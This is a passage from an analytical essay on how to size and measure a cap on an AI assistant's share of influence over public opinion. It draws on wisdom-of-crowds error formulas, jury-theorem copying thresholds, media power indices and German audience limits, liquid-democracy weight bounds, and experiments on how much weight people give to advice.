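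Finally, the case for a cap depends on whether people can check the answer soon enough to learn from it. A household finds out what a boiler repair cost within days, and over time people can shift their attention to whoever gets such things right. A cap would interfere with that, so the case for one is weak on questions like these. People can't check forecasts for the next decade soon enough to learn whom to trust, so they are more likely to follow whoever sounds confident or whoever they already listen to.

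The case for a cap is therefore strongest on questions with thin-tailed estimates, little shared bias and no quick feedback. An assistant answers all kinds of questions in one conversation, so the specification would have to list the kinds it covers, and the inspector would have to estimate the system's share on only those questions.

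## Setting the size of the cap

Once a specification lists the questions it covers, somebody has to choose the size of the cap. One method sets it at the share of influence that would make the population's average opinion as accurate as possible, which requires estimating how accurate the AI system and the population are. Another limits how far the system could move that average if it gave the worst possible answers, regardless of how accurate it is. For the same system, the first method can produce a cap of 45% and the second a cap of 2%.

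### The share that minimises error

Suppose the crowd's average opinion without the AI has an expected squared error of v, and the AI's answers have an expected squared error of e². Neither is biased, and the AI's errors are independent of the crowd's. If the AI has an influence share of w, the squared error of the combined opinion is

w² × e² + (1 − w)² × v

which is smallest when

w = v / (v + e²)

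This is a special case of a theorem that Tian and colleagues prove in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*. The theorem is that unbiased, independent estimates combine best if and only if each source's share is proportional to its accuracy, which they define as 1 divided by the variance of its estimates.

In a simple example, 1,000 people with equal influence answer questions on a scale from 0 to 100, each with a typical error of 20 points, and an AI answers with a typical error of 5. A person's squared error is 400 and the AI's is 25, so the AI's answer should count as much as 16 people's. Its best share of influence is therefore 16/1,016, or 1.6%.

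If any two people's errors instead have a correlation of 0.05, the crowd's squared error rises from 0.4 to 20.4, so the 1,000 people are only as accurate as about 19.6 independent ones. The AI is still as accurate as 16, so its best share is now 16/35.6, or 45%. Anyone who compared two people's answers over a few dozen questions would probably not notice this correlation, yet it multiplies the best share by 28. With a million people, the best share is 0.0016% if errors are independent and 44% if they are correlated.

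| AI's influence share | Squared error if people's errors are independent | Squared error if they correlate at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 | 20.4 |
| 1.6% | 0.4 | 19.7 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 18.5 |
| 26% | 1.9 | 12.9 |
| 45% | 5.2 | 11.2 |

A regulator who assumed independence and set a 5% cap would leave the correlated crowd with a squared error of 18.5 when 11.2 was possible, or a typical error of 4.3 points instead of 3.4. A regulator who assumed correlation and allowed 45% could leave the independent crowd with a squared error of 5.2 instead of 0.4, or a typical error of 2.3 points instead of 0.6. If the regulator doesn't know whether the crowd is independent or correlated, a share of about 26% gives a squared error roughly 1.6 above the best possible in both cases.

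These harms are not quite symmetrical in practice, because a cap only sets a maximum. A 45% cap does not harm the independent crowd if people give the AI only 2% of the influence, but a 5% cap holds back the correlated crowd whenever people would have given the AI more than that.

The error grows equally fast on either side of the best share, so an AI with twice its best share is no better than no AI. Twice the best share is 3.1% for the independent crowd and 90% for the correlated crowd. For the independent crowd, a 5% share is slightly worse than none.

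The formula also assumes that the AI's errors are uncorrelated with the crowd's, which is doubtful for a language model that learned from what people wrote. If the AI's errors had a correlation of 0.8 with the errors of the correlated crowd's average, its best share would fall from 45% to 25%. Above a correlation of about 0.9, its best share would be zero, because it would mostly repeat the crowd's mistakes and add some of its own.

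### When people are biased

In *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, Tian and colleagues drop the assumption that people are right on average. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model and ask which distribution of social power makes the average final opinion least biased.

If everyone errs in the same direction, the best distribution gives all the influence to the least biased members. Suppose people put the cost of a boiler repair £15 too low on average and an assistant puts it £5 too low. If the assistant's share of influence is w, the group's estimate is too low by £15 − £10 × w, so the error is smallest when w is 100%. The assistant's share reaches 100% only if everyone else gives up their starting opinion completely while the assistant keeps its own. A model with frozen weights already keeps its own, so by this standard the 100% share that made the DeGroot measure useless would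 be the ideal result.

If everybody is known to guess too low, an inspector could identify the least biased source without knowing the truth, because it would have the highest average guess. But this method would make a source that guesses far too high look like the best one.

If some members guess too high and others too low, their biases can cancel. If people guess £15 too low and an assistant guesses £10 too high, giving the assistant a 60% share removes the bias, since 0.4 × 15 = 0.6 × 10. Even an assistant that guessed £45 too high would have a best share of 25%. The best share depends only on the ratio between the biases, so it would still be 60% if harder repairs put people £18 too low and the first assistant £12 too high.

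This makes it possible to measure biases on old questions and apply the result to new ones, provided the ratio holds. If it doesn't, the damage can be substantial, though Tian and colleagues prove a limit on it. If an update turned the assistant's £10 overestimate into a £10 underestimate, a 60% share would leave the group's estimate £12 too low. If the update made the assistant's estimate £30 too low, the group's would be £24 too low, which is worse than the £15 error it would have had without the assistant.

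Removing bias can also increase the total error. Suppose the crowd is so large that its random errors vanish, and the assistant's answers vary around their £10 overestimate with a standard deviation of £20. At a 60% share the bias is gone, but the typical error is £12. At 37% the group's estimate is about £6 too low on average, but its typical error is only £9.40. Tian and colleagues favour removing the bias first and then choosing the least noisy of the remaining distributions, because they consider a narrow spread around a wrong value a poor result. That seems right for someone adding up many estimates, such as an insurer budgeting for every boiler in a city, because random errors cancel in the total while biases accumulate. A household with one boiler would do better with a 37% share.

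### Limiting the worst case

On a scale from 0 to 100, a source can change its own opinion by at most 100 points, so a source with a share of c can move the average by at most 100 × c points, whatever its accuracy. With a 5% share, even replacing the system overnight with a completely different one could eventually move the average by at most 5 points.

A regulator can then choose c based on how close the decisions at stake are. If the average is 52 and the decision turns on whether it is above 50, a source with less than 2% of the influence cannot reverse it. This method needs only the margin, while the accuracy method needs estimates of the crowd's error, the AI's error and the overlap between them.

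No cap above zero protects every decision, because some will be closer than any margin the regulator picks. Suppose the averages on contested questions are spread evenly between 40 and 60. A source with a 2% share could reverse at most a fifth of those decisions, those between 48 and 52. A source with a 5% share could reverse up to half, and one with a 0.5% share up to one in twenty. Somebody therefore has to decide how many close decisions a single source may be able to reverse.

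The method has other limits. It needs a scale with a minimum and a maximum, because a source that can name any price can move an average price by any amount. The share has to be measured among the people making the decision, because a town that uses an assistant twice as much as the rest of the country can move twice as far. If several systems make the same mistakes, their shifts can also add up.

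For the 1,000 people, the two methods give similar caps if errors are independent: 1.6% for accuracy and 2% for a decision with a 2-point margin. With correlated errors, the accuracy method gives a cap of 45%, which would let the AI move the average by 45 points. A 2% cap would leave a squared error of 19.6, barely better than having no AI. The two caps therefore differ most when people share errors, which is also when an accurate outside source would help them most.

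### Questions settled by a vote

On a yes/no question, a group's accuracy depends on whether the majority is right, not on how close an average is to the truth. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

To study voters who are not independent, theorists add an opinion leader, an outside source that does not vote. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise follows their own judgement. In the early version by Boland, Proschan and Tong, the leader was as competent as the voters. Goodin and Spiekermann later let their competence differ and found a threshold for π beyond which the jury theorem fails. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) extends the threshold to any number of options and to voters of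 unequal competence, some of whom may be unreliable or malicious.

Their threshold depends on the electorate's margin, Δp. This is how much more often voters, on average and left to themselves, support the right option than any wrong one. Suppose the leader backs a wrong option. The right option keeps a fraction 1 − π of its own support, while the wrong option keeps the same fraction of its support and gains π. The right option stays ahead as long as (1 − π) × Δp is greater than π, which gives

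π < Δp / (1 + Δp)

| Voters who would be right on their own (yes/no question) | Margin Δp | Threshold for copying |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 9.1% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 16.7% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 33.3% |

Below the threshold, a very large electorate gets the right answer even if the leader is always wrong, while above it the electorate is right only when the leader is. Suppose a million voters are each right 60% of the time and the leader is wrong. The right side gets 50.4% of the vote if 16% of voters copy the leader, but 49.8% if 17% do. In the earlier examples, the average opinion gets worse gradually as a share moves away from its best value, but here one more percentage point of copying can reverse the outcome.

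If voters don't influence one another after hearing the leader, the probability that a voter copies the leader is also the leader's share of influence on the average vote, so a cap can use the same number. For an electorate that would be 52% right, the threshold is 3.8%, about twice the 2% from the worst-case method. The thresholds differ because the voting model treats 52% as the result without the leader, while the worst-case method treats it as a result that may already include the source's full support, which the source could switch to the other side.

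Smaller groups need a cap further below the threshold, so a cap just under it would suit a national vote much better than a committee. Karge and colleagues derive how many voters are enough to guarantee a given chance of success, however bad the leader. With three options, a margin of 0.3 and a target of 95%, 82 voters are enough if nobody copies. At 10% copying the number is 256, and at 20%, still below the threshold of 23%, it is about 4,600.

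*First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, applies the model to AI advice. Each member of a panel ranks possible answers by plausibility, for example flu, a cold and pneumonia for one patient. Members then see the AI's ranking and, at the same time, either adopt its first choice with probability π or keep their own. The answer that most members put first wins. Only first choices count, so the results don't cover the rest of the ranking.

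In the worked example, 50 people choose among three answers with a margin of 0.3. The AI is right only 20% of the time, and people copy it 10% of the time. The formula guarantees that the right answer wins with a probability of at least 15.85%, compared with 79% if nobody copies. Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and the actual chance can be much higher. If each person alone would pick the right answer 53% of the time and each wrong one 23%, the right answer wins about 92% of the time with the AI and 99% without it.

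The guarantee falls as copying increases even when the AI is always right. Karge and colleagues explain that the underlying proof lets the leader, here the AI, approve every wrong option as well as the right one. The drop therefore comes from the borrowed formula and is not general evidence about AI advice. A regulator could use the threshold to set a cap, but should not use the guarantee to argue that an accurate AI does harm.

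An accurate leader can do harm in a different way. If a leader is right 90% of the time, and voters who are right 60% of the time on their own copy the leader 20% of the time, each voter's accuracy rises to 66%. But 20% is above the threshold of 16.7%, so a large electorate that was almost never wrong is now wrong whenever the leader is, on one question in ten. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) describes a similar paradox, that the jury theorem can fail if the leader's opinions are reliable. This could easily happen in the copying model, because people would presumably copy a reliable leader more often.

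Correlations between votes give some evidence of whether such a leader exists. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², because the leader links two votes only when both voters copy. The 16.7% threshold then corresponds to a correlation of 0.028. If copying were the only source of correlation, a value of 0.05 would mean that voters copy the leader 22% of the time, which is enough for the leader to decide the outcome when each voter is right 60% of the time. But votes can also correlate because people read the same news or remember the same events. A correlation of 0.05 therefore doesn't prove that there is a dominant leader of this kind, though a correlation near zero rules one out.

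### Strict or loose

The main argument for a strict cap is that nobody can be sure how accurate an AI system is on the questions that matter. Its developer may have tested it on questions with known answers, but a cap is most useful for questions whose answers become known late or never. The developer can also replace the model overnight, and tests of the old version are weak evidence of how accurate the new one is.

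The correlated crowd shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose that on some questions the AI's typical error is 40 points instead of 5. With a 45% share, the crowd's typical error on those questions is about 18 points. With a 5% share it is 4.7, close to the 4.5 it would be without any AI. The 5% cap gives a lower average squared error than the 45% share if the AI fails this badly on more than about one question in 44.

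The e² in the accuracy formula should be the AI's average squared error over everything it might do, including its failures, and calculating it this way could bring the two methods closer. If the AI has a typical error of 5 on nine questions in ten and 40 on the tenth, its average squared error is 182.5 and its best share falls from 45% to 10%. A regulator who thinks that failures could be both common and large will then get a small cap from the accuracy formula too. The remaining disagreement would be about how likely the failures are, which people can collect evidence about.

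Those who prefer a loose cap can reply that a strict one does some harm on every question, while the failure it guards against may never happen. People's own errors are rarely independent, and even a correlation of 0.05 makes a good outside source very valuable. Any influence a cap takes from an assistant also goes to someone else. Accuracy may improve if it goes to many people whose errors are mostly independent, but if it goes to a popular broadcaster who is less accurate than the assistant, the population ends up worse informed and just as dependent on one source.

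The argument for a strict cap still seems stronger for close public decisions. At worst, a strict cap loses the improvement the AI would have brought, which leaves the population about where it would have been without the AI. With a loose cap, the loss can be as large as the AI's share of influence times the whole scale. For such decisions, a cap of around 2% follows from a margin that anyone can look up, so setting it doesn't require trusting the developer's accuracy figures.

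The argument is weaker for questions that people get badly wrong on their own, such as how dangerous a drug interaction is, because being no worse off than without the AI can still mean being badly wrong. For these questions, a regulator could start with a strict cap, raise it as independent tests accumulate, and return to the strict cap whenever the developer changes the model, until the new version passes the same tests.

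## What existing limits on influence show

Regulators have tried for decades to limit how much one broadcaster or newspaper owner can influence voters. People who design voting systems face a similar problem when some voters collect other people's votes. Both cases show what happens when someone has to measure influence, choose a numerical limit and enforce it.

### The media power index

In 2003 the US Federal Communications Commission tried to measure all news media on one scale. Its Diversity Index gave television 33.8% of the weight, newspapers 28.8%, radio 24.9% and the internet 12.5%. It divided each platform's weight equally among the outlets in a local market, so in a city with five radio stations, each counted for 4.98%. The economist Andrea Prat points out in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that the New York Times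 therefore counted for no more than the Staten Island Advance. A federal appeals court struck the index down.

Prat's alternative starts from the individual voter. If a voter follows four news sources, each has a quarter of that voter's attention. A source's attention share is the average of its shares across all voters. Kennedy and Prat illustrate this in *Where do people get their news?* with three equal groups of voters. The first watches only TV1, the second watches TV2 and reads newspaper 1, and the third reads newspaper 2 and two news websites.

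| | TV1 | TV2, newspaper 1 (each) | Newspaper 2, websites (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Share of the platform's audience | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attention share | 33.3% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Largest lead it could erase | 50 points | 20 points | 12.5 points |

Ratings and circulation figures are the same for all six sources, yet TV1 is the only source its viewers have.

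The last row is the media power index. Suppose candidate B would win a share s of the vote if all news were fair. The owner of some outlets, with a combined attention share of a, then turns them all towards candidate A, who gains that fraction of B's voters. B is left with (1 − a) × s. The owner can force a tie if this equals one half, so the largest s it can overcome is 1/(2(1 − a)). B's lead was 2s − 1, which gives

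power = a / (1 − a)

TV1 could turn a 75–25 result into a tie. TV2, with a sixth of all attention, could do the same to a 60–40 result. This is another form of the copying threshold from jury theory, where 16.7% was also the point at which voters who are right 60% of the time start to follow a leader into error.

Prat's *Media Power* (2015) derives the formula from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The owner cares only about the election and gives up profit and reputation for it. Voters don't suspect bias or switch to other sources, and rival outlets don't respond. Each voter remembers only one news item. If only a fraction ν of voters take the news at face value, νa replaces a in the formula.

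The assumption about memory isn't always the most pessimistic one. In another of Prat's examples, a website has a 15% attention share, which gives it a power of 0.176 under the simple formula a/(1 − a). For 30% of voters, it is one of three sources. If these voters remember many items, they side with the majority of what they have read. The website supplies a third of those items, all favouring A, so A keeps the majority until three-quarters of the fair news favours B. Under the worst combination of good and bad memories across the electorate, the website's power is 0.5. In Prat's US data, the full worst case was roughly double the simple formula's result, although the ranking of media companies hardly changed. A regulator who used the formula as a guaranteed ceiling would therefore underestimate the risk.

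For 2012, Prat puts the power of News Corp, the owner of Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, at 0.22, ahead of Comcast at 0.15 and Time Warner at 0.12. For 2017, Kennedy and Prat give News Corp an attention share of 10.4% and a power of 0.116. *Who Controls the Votes?* (Kurczy 2018) expresses the same result as 5.8% of voters changing sides, which changes the gap between the candidates by 11.6 points.

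Actual influence is probably much smaller than in the worst case. Prat also fitted the model to a study of Fox News's arrival on cable television, which raised the Republican vote in 2000 by at most 0.7 percentage points. That implies that Fox News has a power of 0.014 and that only 8.5% of the electorate is naive. Another study's estimate of how viewing affects votes implies a power of 0.087, about six times as much. A worst-case index avoids choosing between such estimates, but it treats every owner as a propagandist.

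In the 36 countries Kennedy and Prat studied, the leading media organisation had an average attention share of about 12%, and its share was never below 8%. The BBC had 25.1%, enough to erase a 34-point lead in the worst case. Of the 88 organisations that ranked in some country's top three, 72 were mainly broadcasters and only four were mainly internet companies, though Facebook made the top three in 14 countries. Even if only a quarter of voters were naive, every country would still have an organisation that could move 1% of the vote.

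Kennedy and Prat also calculate the concentration index that competition authorities use, with attention shares in place of market shares. It is the sum of squared shares from the theorem on crowds, multiplied by 10,000. The United States scores 317, equivalent to about 32 equal sources, and the United Kingdom scores 1,268, equivalent to about eight. Competition authorities call a market moderately concentrated from 1,500 upwards, and only Taiwan, at 1,526, reaches that. The British news market falls below that threshold even though one organisation has a quarter of the attention.

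### How firm the attention figures are

Kennedy and Prat drew on an online survey that asked more than 72,000 people which news sources they had used in the past week. As a check, they repeated the calculation with a 2012 telephone survey of Americans and a 2016 face-to-face survey of Britons. Their power figures convert back into the following attention shares.

| | Online survey, 2017 | Telephone (US, 2012) or face-to-face (UK, 2016) |
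|---|---|---|
| News Corp, US | 10.4% | 18% |
| Facebook, US | 5.8% | 1% |
| BBC, UK | 25.1% | 39% |
| ITV News, UK | 4.8% | 16% |

Some of the American difference reflects real change over five years. But the British surveys were only a year apart, and the BBC would be under a 30% cap in one and over it in the other. Kennedy and Prat are satisfied because the rankings are similar, which is fair for their purpose, but applying a cap also requires accurate levels.

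The surveys also record which sources people use but not for how long, so someone who watches the BBC for an hour a day and glances at a website once a week counts as giving them equal attention. Attention share covers only the news media, but people also hear news from one another. Suppose Britons gave half their attention to the media and half to other people, so that the BBC had about 12.5% of the total. If the BBC never changed its view, its influence share in the Friedkin–Johnsen model would be 11% at a susceptibility of 0.5 and 33% at 0.8.

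Prat proposes that an attention share above some threshold should trigger a review of a media merger, but doesn't name the threshold. Britain has used attention shares in this way. When 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky in 2017, the European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority then looked at news, where Sky had about 6% of attention and News Corp, which Rupert Murdoch controlled along with Fox, had about 3%. It recommended blocking the deal unless Fox sold Sky News, and the merger never went through.

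The combined group would have had about 10%, less than the BBC or ITN. The authority considered those two less worrying because the BBC's funding and governance commit it to impartiality and ITN's three channels have separate editors. It was therefore more concerned about a smaller share under one owner than a larger share under constraints, a distinction that a single percentage can't capture. An AI developer would no doubt want its own safeguards to count in the same way, and whoever sets a cap would have to decide in advance whether they do.

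### Germany's limit on television audiences

Germany's state media treaty, an agreement among the federal states, does set a numerical threshold. A private television group is presumed to have dominant power over opinion once its channels reach an average audience share of 30% over a year, or 25% if the group also dominates a related media market. These thresholds came out of political negotiation and, unlike Prat's index, were not derived from a model of voting. The Commission on Concentration in the Media (KEK) uses television ratings to check whether groups reach them.

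That makes the rule easy to apply. *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2025) reports that the two big private groups, RTL and ProSiebenSat.1, have a combined share of just over 35%, so a merger would probably exceed the limit. Public channels hold more than 50%, but the limit doesn't apply to them.

In its eighth report, published in July 2025, the KEK itself found the rule inadequate because it is built on television, while people increasingly get their news from large platforms that select content with algorithms and AI. The KEK has been warning about this shift since 2018, and it expects AI to speed up concentration because a few companies control most of the data the technology needs.

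The rule becomes less effective as television's share of news attention falls. If television takes 60% of a population's attention to news, a group with 30% of television has 18% of all news attention. If television's part falls to 30%, the same group has only 9% but is just as close to the legal limit. An AI assistant's audience share is zero under the rule, however many people rely on it. Audience shares also count football and films, so even within television they are a rough guide to a group's share of news attention.

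The reform is at an early stage in the states' published documents. Meese (2025), in *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*, describes the aims that the states' Broadcasting Commission adopted in October 2025. They include extending concentration law, particularly to platforms, but contain no draft rules. AI services appear under a separate heading, transparency and liability, where the options include compulsory source citations and links, and plausibility checks that compare AI answers with reliable sources. These duties concern the quality of each answer. An assistant could meet all of them and still be the main source of news for half the country, because the key points don't name AI services among the targets of concentration law.

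European law has also moved towards case-by-case judgement. Article 22 of the European Media Freedom Act requires member states to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect media pluralism and editorial independence, separately from competition law. It lists factors to weigh, including the effect on public opinion, but sets no percentage limit. A merger test does not cover a company that grows without buying others, which is how an assistant would most likely gain influence.

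The KEK sees promise in the Act for another reason. It has offered to become the independent auditor of the systems that measure audiences. An influence cap would need an independent auditor, because otherwise the figures would come from the companies it restricts.

### Delegated voting

In delegated or "liquid" voting, people can vote directly or hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on together with any others they have collected. A person's weight is the number of votes they end up casting. In the DeGroot model, everyone who delegates gives all their attention to one person, and everyone who votes directly is a stubborn source. A direct voter's influence share is their weight divided by the number of voters, so a limit on weight is an influence cap.

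The worry about concentrated influence comes from cases such as Germany's Pirate Party, which ran its internal votes on LiquidFeedback, a platform for delegated voting. Some members became "super-voters" who held many delegations. Kling and colleagues found that these members had great power in theory but often voted with the majority.

Researchers say that delegation does no harm if its loss of accuracy compared with direct voting shrinks to nothing as the electorate grows. The main condition is that the largest weight grows more slowly than the electorate. Suppose n votes end up with delegates who, weighted by the votes they hold, are right with probability 0.5 + ε on average, independently of one another. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most

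exp(−2ε²n² / sum of squared weights)

If nobody's weight exceeds w, the sum of squared weights is at most w × n, so the chance of a wrong decision is at most exp(−2ε²n/w), where n is the number of votes and ε is how far each delegate's accuracy exceeds 50%. This bound goes to zero as n grows if w/n does. With a million votes and delegates who are right 60% of the time, a largest weight of 1,000 keeps the risk below one in 400 million. A largest weight of 100,000 only guarantees that the risk is below about 82%.

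By the same inequality, the risk of a wrong majority in an electorate of fixed size stays below 1% if delegates are right 60% of the time and nobody holds more than 0.43% of the votes. If delegates are right 52% of the time, the cap is 0.017%. These caps are far below the 16.7% for a single dominant source because they allow for every delegate holding the maximum share. They are also cautious, since Hoeffding's inequality often overstates the risk.

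Kahng and colleagues proved that no rule by which voters look only at their own neighbours can sometimes beat direct voting without ever doing worse. They found a rule that can, but it uses the whole network and caps the weight any voter can collect. Gölz and colleagues suggested that voters name several acceptable delegates, so that the system can choose among them to keep the largest weight low without refusing anybody's delegation.

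Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, drop the assumption that votes are independent. People choose their delegates, then a public event occurs, such as an audit report or a misleading rumour, and then the delegates vote. Suppose the event has two equally likely outcomes. One voter is always right under the first outcome and right 40% of the time under the second, while everyone else is right 60% of the time under either. The first voter is right 70% of the time on average, so everyone else delegates to that person. A large electorate would be right almost every time if people voted directly, but with this delegation it is right 70% of the time.

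A cap would have prevented this. When the star voter is wrong, the others outvote them as long as the star voter's share of the votes stays below the 16.7% copying threshold.

No cap could fix the failure in Gilbert and colleagues' second example. Half the voters are steady and are right 60% of the time after either event. The other half are unreliable, always right after one event but right only 30% of the time after the other. If everybody votes directly, nobody has more than one vote, yet the electorate is almost always wrong after the second event, because only 45% of votes are correct. If each unreliable voter delegates to a different steady one, each steady voter casts two votes and the group is almost always right, even though the steady voters are less accurate on average. A cap of one vote each would prevent this delegation and leave the electorate wrong half the time.

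Gilbert and colleagues propose rules that account for both events, for example by allowing delegation only to people who are better after either one. One of their guarantees bounds each delegate's weight when only a limited number of voters are aware of any one person. If that number is at most three, and the margins in the rule allow up to 11 steps of delegation, the bound is 265,720 votes, which constrains a delegate only in a very large electorate. The guarantee would not bound the weight of an AI system that everyone knows about.

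### Nominal weight and expected weight

On LiquidFeedback, a delegation lapses whenever the person who made it votes directly. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a delegate's nominal weight, which counts everyone whose vote could reach them, from their expected weight, which counts each vote by its probability of arriving. If each person relies on their delegate with probability p, a vote k steps away arrives with probability pᵏ. Someone with two direct delegations has an expected weight of 1 + 2p, and someone at the end of a chain of two delegations has 1 + p + p². At p = 0.5 these are 2 and 1.75, although both people have a nominal weight of 3.

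Grossi and colleagues prove that expected weight equals Random Walk Decay centrality, a known network measure that is quick to compute. This measure differs from PageRank when people delegate in a circle. For two people who delegate to each other at p = 0.5, PageRank gives each a power of 2, which equals the total number of votes, while the expected weight of each is 1.5.

They conclude that lapsing delegations limit power naturally, since at p = 0.5 even an endless chain adds at most one expected vote. This holds for chains, but someone with a million direct delegations still expects 500,000 extra votes, and an assistant with a large audience is much more like that person than like a chain. Expected weight also understates the danger when few people turn up to vote, because a delegate's actual weight can then approach the nominal weight.

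### Which weights anyone can read off

| | Media power index | German audience limit | Delegated voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Attention share, voter by voter | Share of television viewing | Votes that one person casts |
| Threshold | None set | 30% a year, by treaty | Slower growth than the electorate |
| Check | Surveys of news use | Television ratings | Count of delegations |
| Main weakness | Surveys disagree, and talk between people is missing | Platforms and AI are missing | Shared errors are missing |

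Only delegated voting has weights that an inspector can measure exactly, because each vote goes to one person at a time and the platform records where it went. There is no such record for attention, which people divide among many sources and misremember in surveys. They also repeat what they heard without noting the source. Estimating how much attention goes to an AI system is therefore a separate problem.

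Even an exact count of delegated votes covers only one route of influence. A super-voter who persuades a thousand people to vote the same way directly gains a thousand votes that don't appear in the delegation record. A platform can also enforce a limit on voting weight by refusing further delegations, with little harm to the people refused, who can still vote directly or choose another delegate. A developer whose assistant exceeds its cap cannot similarly block influence that reaches a user through friends.

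## Estimating an AI system's influence share from data

An estimate of an AI system's influence share depends on how much weight people give the system directly, how far they yield to others at all, and who listens to whom. If people listen to one another evenly, the last of these drops out and the one-source formula becomes

share = w / (1 − a + w)

Here a is people's average susceptibility, and w is the average of each person's susceptibility multiplied by their direct attention to the system. If nobody else influences them, people move a fraction w of the way to the system's answer in one round. Psychologists have measured that fraction for decades.

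### Weight on advice

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then gives a final estimate. The weight on advice is the part of the gap that the person closes:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone expects a boiler repair to cost £100, an assistant says £140, and the person settles on £112. The weight on advice is 12/40, or 0.3. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI suggestions in pathology, interprets a weight of 0 as ignoring the advice, 1 as adopting it, and a negative weight as moving away from it.

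The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and unstable when the two are close. If the first estimate was £100, the assistant said £101 and the person ended at £102, the weight would be 2. An inspector can avoid this problem by giving different answers to two randomly chosen groups. If one group hears £140 and ends at £112 on average, and the other hears £120 and ends at £106, a £20 difference in advice has produced a £6 difference in opinion, so the weight is again 0.3. This method also doesn't require people to state a first estimate, and stating one might make them cling to it.

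*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. *Stuck on Suggestions* puts the rational weight at about 50% when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, so people tend to give advice too little weight. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* makes the same point but notes that people partly adjust to an adviser's reliability, past accuracy and confidence.

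### AI advice against human advice

Studies disagree about whether AI advice gets more weight than human advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect". Participants in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* accepted advice more slowly from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often.

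People's ratings of an adviser are a poor guide to how much its advice influences them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ detectably between the three conditions. A survey of trust would have ranked the chatbots first and would not have shown this lack of effect. But a donation depends on values as well as beliefs, so advice on a matter of fact might have had more influence.

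*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) measured how much weight people give to advice in a forecasting game with 69 participants. Each participant made a forecast about a city's services, saw numerical advice labelled as coming from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then forecast again. When participants saw advice from both AI systems, they gave some weight to each and kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

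These findings don't give a single weight for AI advice. An inspector could start from the 32% to 48% in the meta-analysis, but would need to measure the weight for the system and the kinds of question that the cap covers.

### Why one answer does not give the long-run share

A weight on advice is the product of how readily a person yields to others and how much of that outside influence comes from the assistant. The same weight can therefore come from a stubborn person who listens only to the assistant or from a yielding person who listens to it a little, and these two people contribute very differently to the assistant's share of influence. The table shows every quantity for a weight of 0.3, assuming that people consult the assistant on every question.

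| Susceptibility | Direct attention | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 33.3% | 75% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

The one-off weight is therefore only a lower limit on the share. To separate its two parts, an experimenter could repeat the advice. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a person alone with an assistant that keeps answering £140 first moves from £100 to £112, then eventually settles at £115 if their susceptibility is 0.5 or £124 if it is 0.8, so the experimenter can work out the susceptibility from the final estimate. In practice, people may ignore the tenth repetition because it tells them nothing new, but they might well respond to ten friends who each picked up the same figure. The experiment would then underestimate how far the assistant's answer spreads.

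The weight can also change over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people in long conversations adjusted to an assistant's reliability when they learned the true answers, but not when they didn't. A weight measured once is therefore most likely to stay accurate on questions without quick feedback, which is also where the case for a cap is strongest.

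### Surveys and usage logs

An experiment measures how much an answer sways people who see it, but not how often people ask for one. Liu and Sinchaisri treat these as separate parts of an assistant's influence. In their game, when getting the personal assistant's advice took an extra step, some participants never sought it and others tried but failed to get it.

A developer's logs can show how many questions people ask and on which topics, but not how many other questions they form opinions on without asking. If people form opinions on 20 factual questions a week, ask an assistant about two of them and give its answers a weight of 0.4, its average weight across all 20 is 0.04. At a susceptibility of 0.8, the assistant's share is then 16.7%. If people instead form opinions on 40 questions a week and still ask the assistant about two, the share is 9.1%, but the logs would be the same.

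Surveys can cover sources other than the AI system, but their results differed widely even for the BBC. An inspector would need to survey people about how they last settled a particular question, then check their answers against logs from the same people.

Publishers' records miss most of the reading that people do through AI systems, because the records include only readers who click through to the source. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, reports an estimate that people click on roughly one in twenty of the links that AI systems cite.

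### Fitting the influence matrix

If people don't listen to one another evenly, the inspector also needs the influence matrix. One way to estimate it is to record everyone's opinion each round and find the weights that best explain the changes. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this by least squares in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. They choose the matrix, with each row summing to 1, that minimises the squared gaps between the opinions in each round and those the model predicts from the round before. For the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they fit the susceptibilities at the same time.

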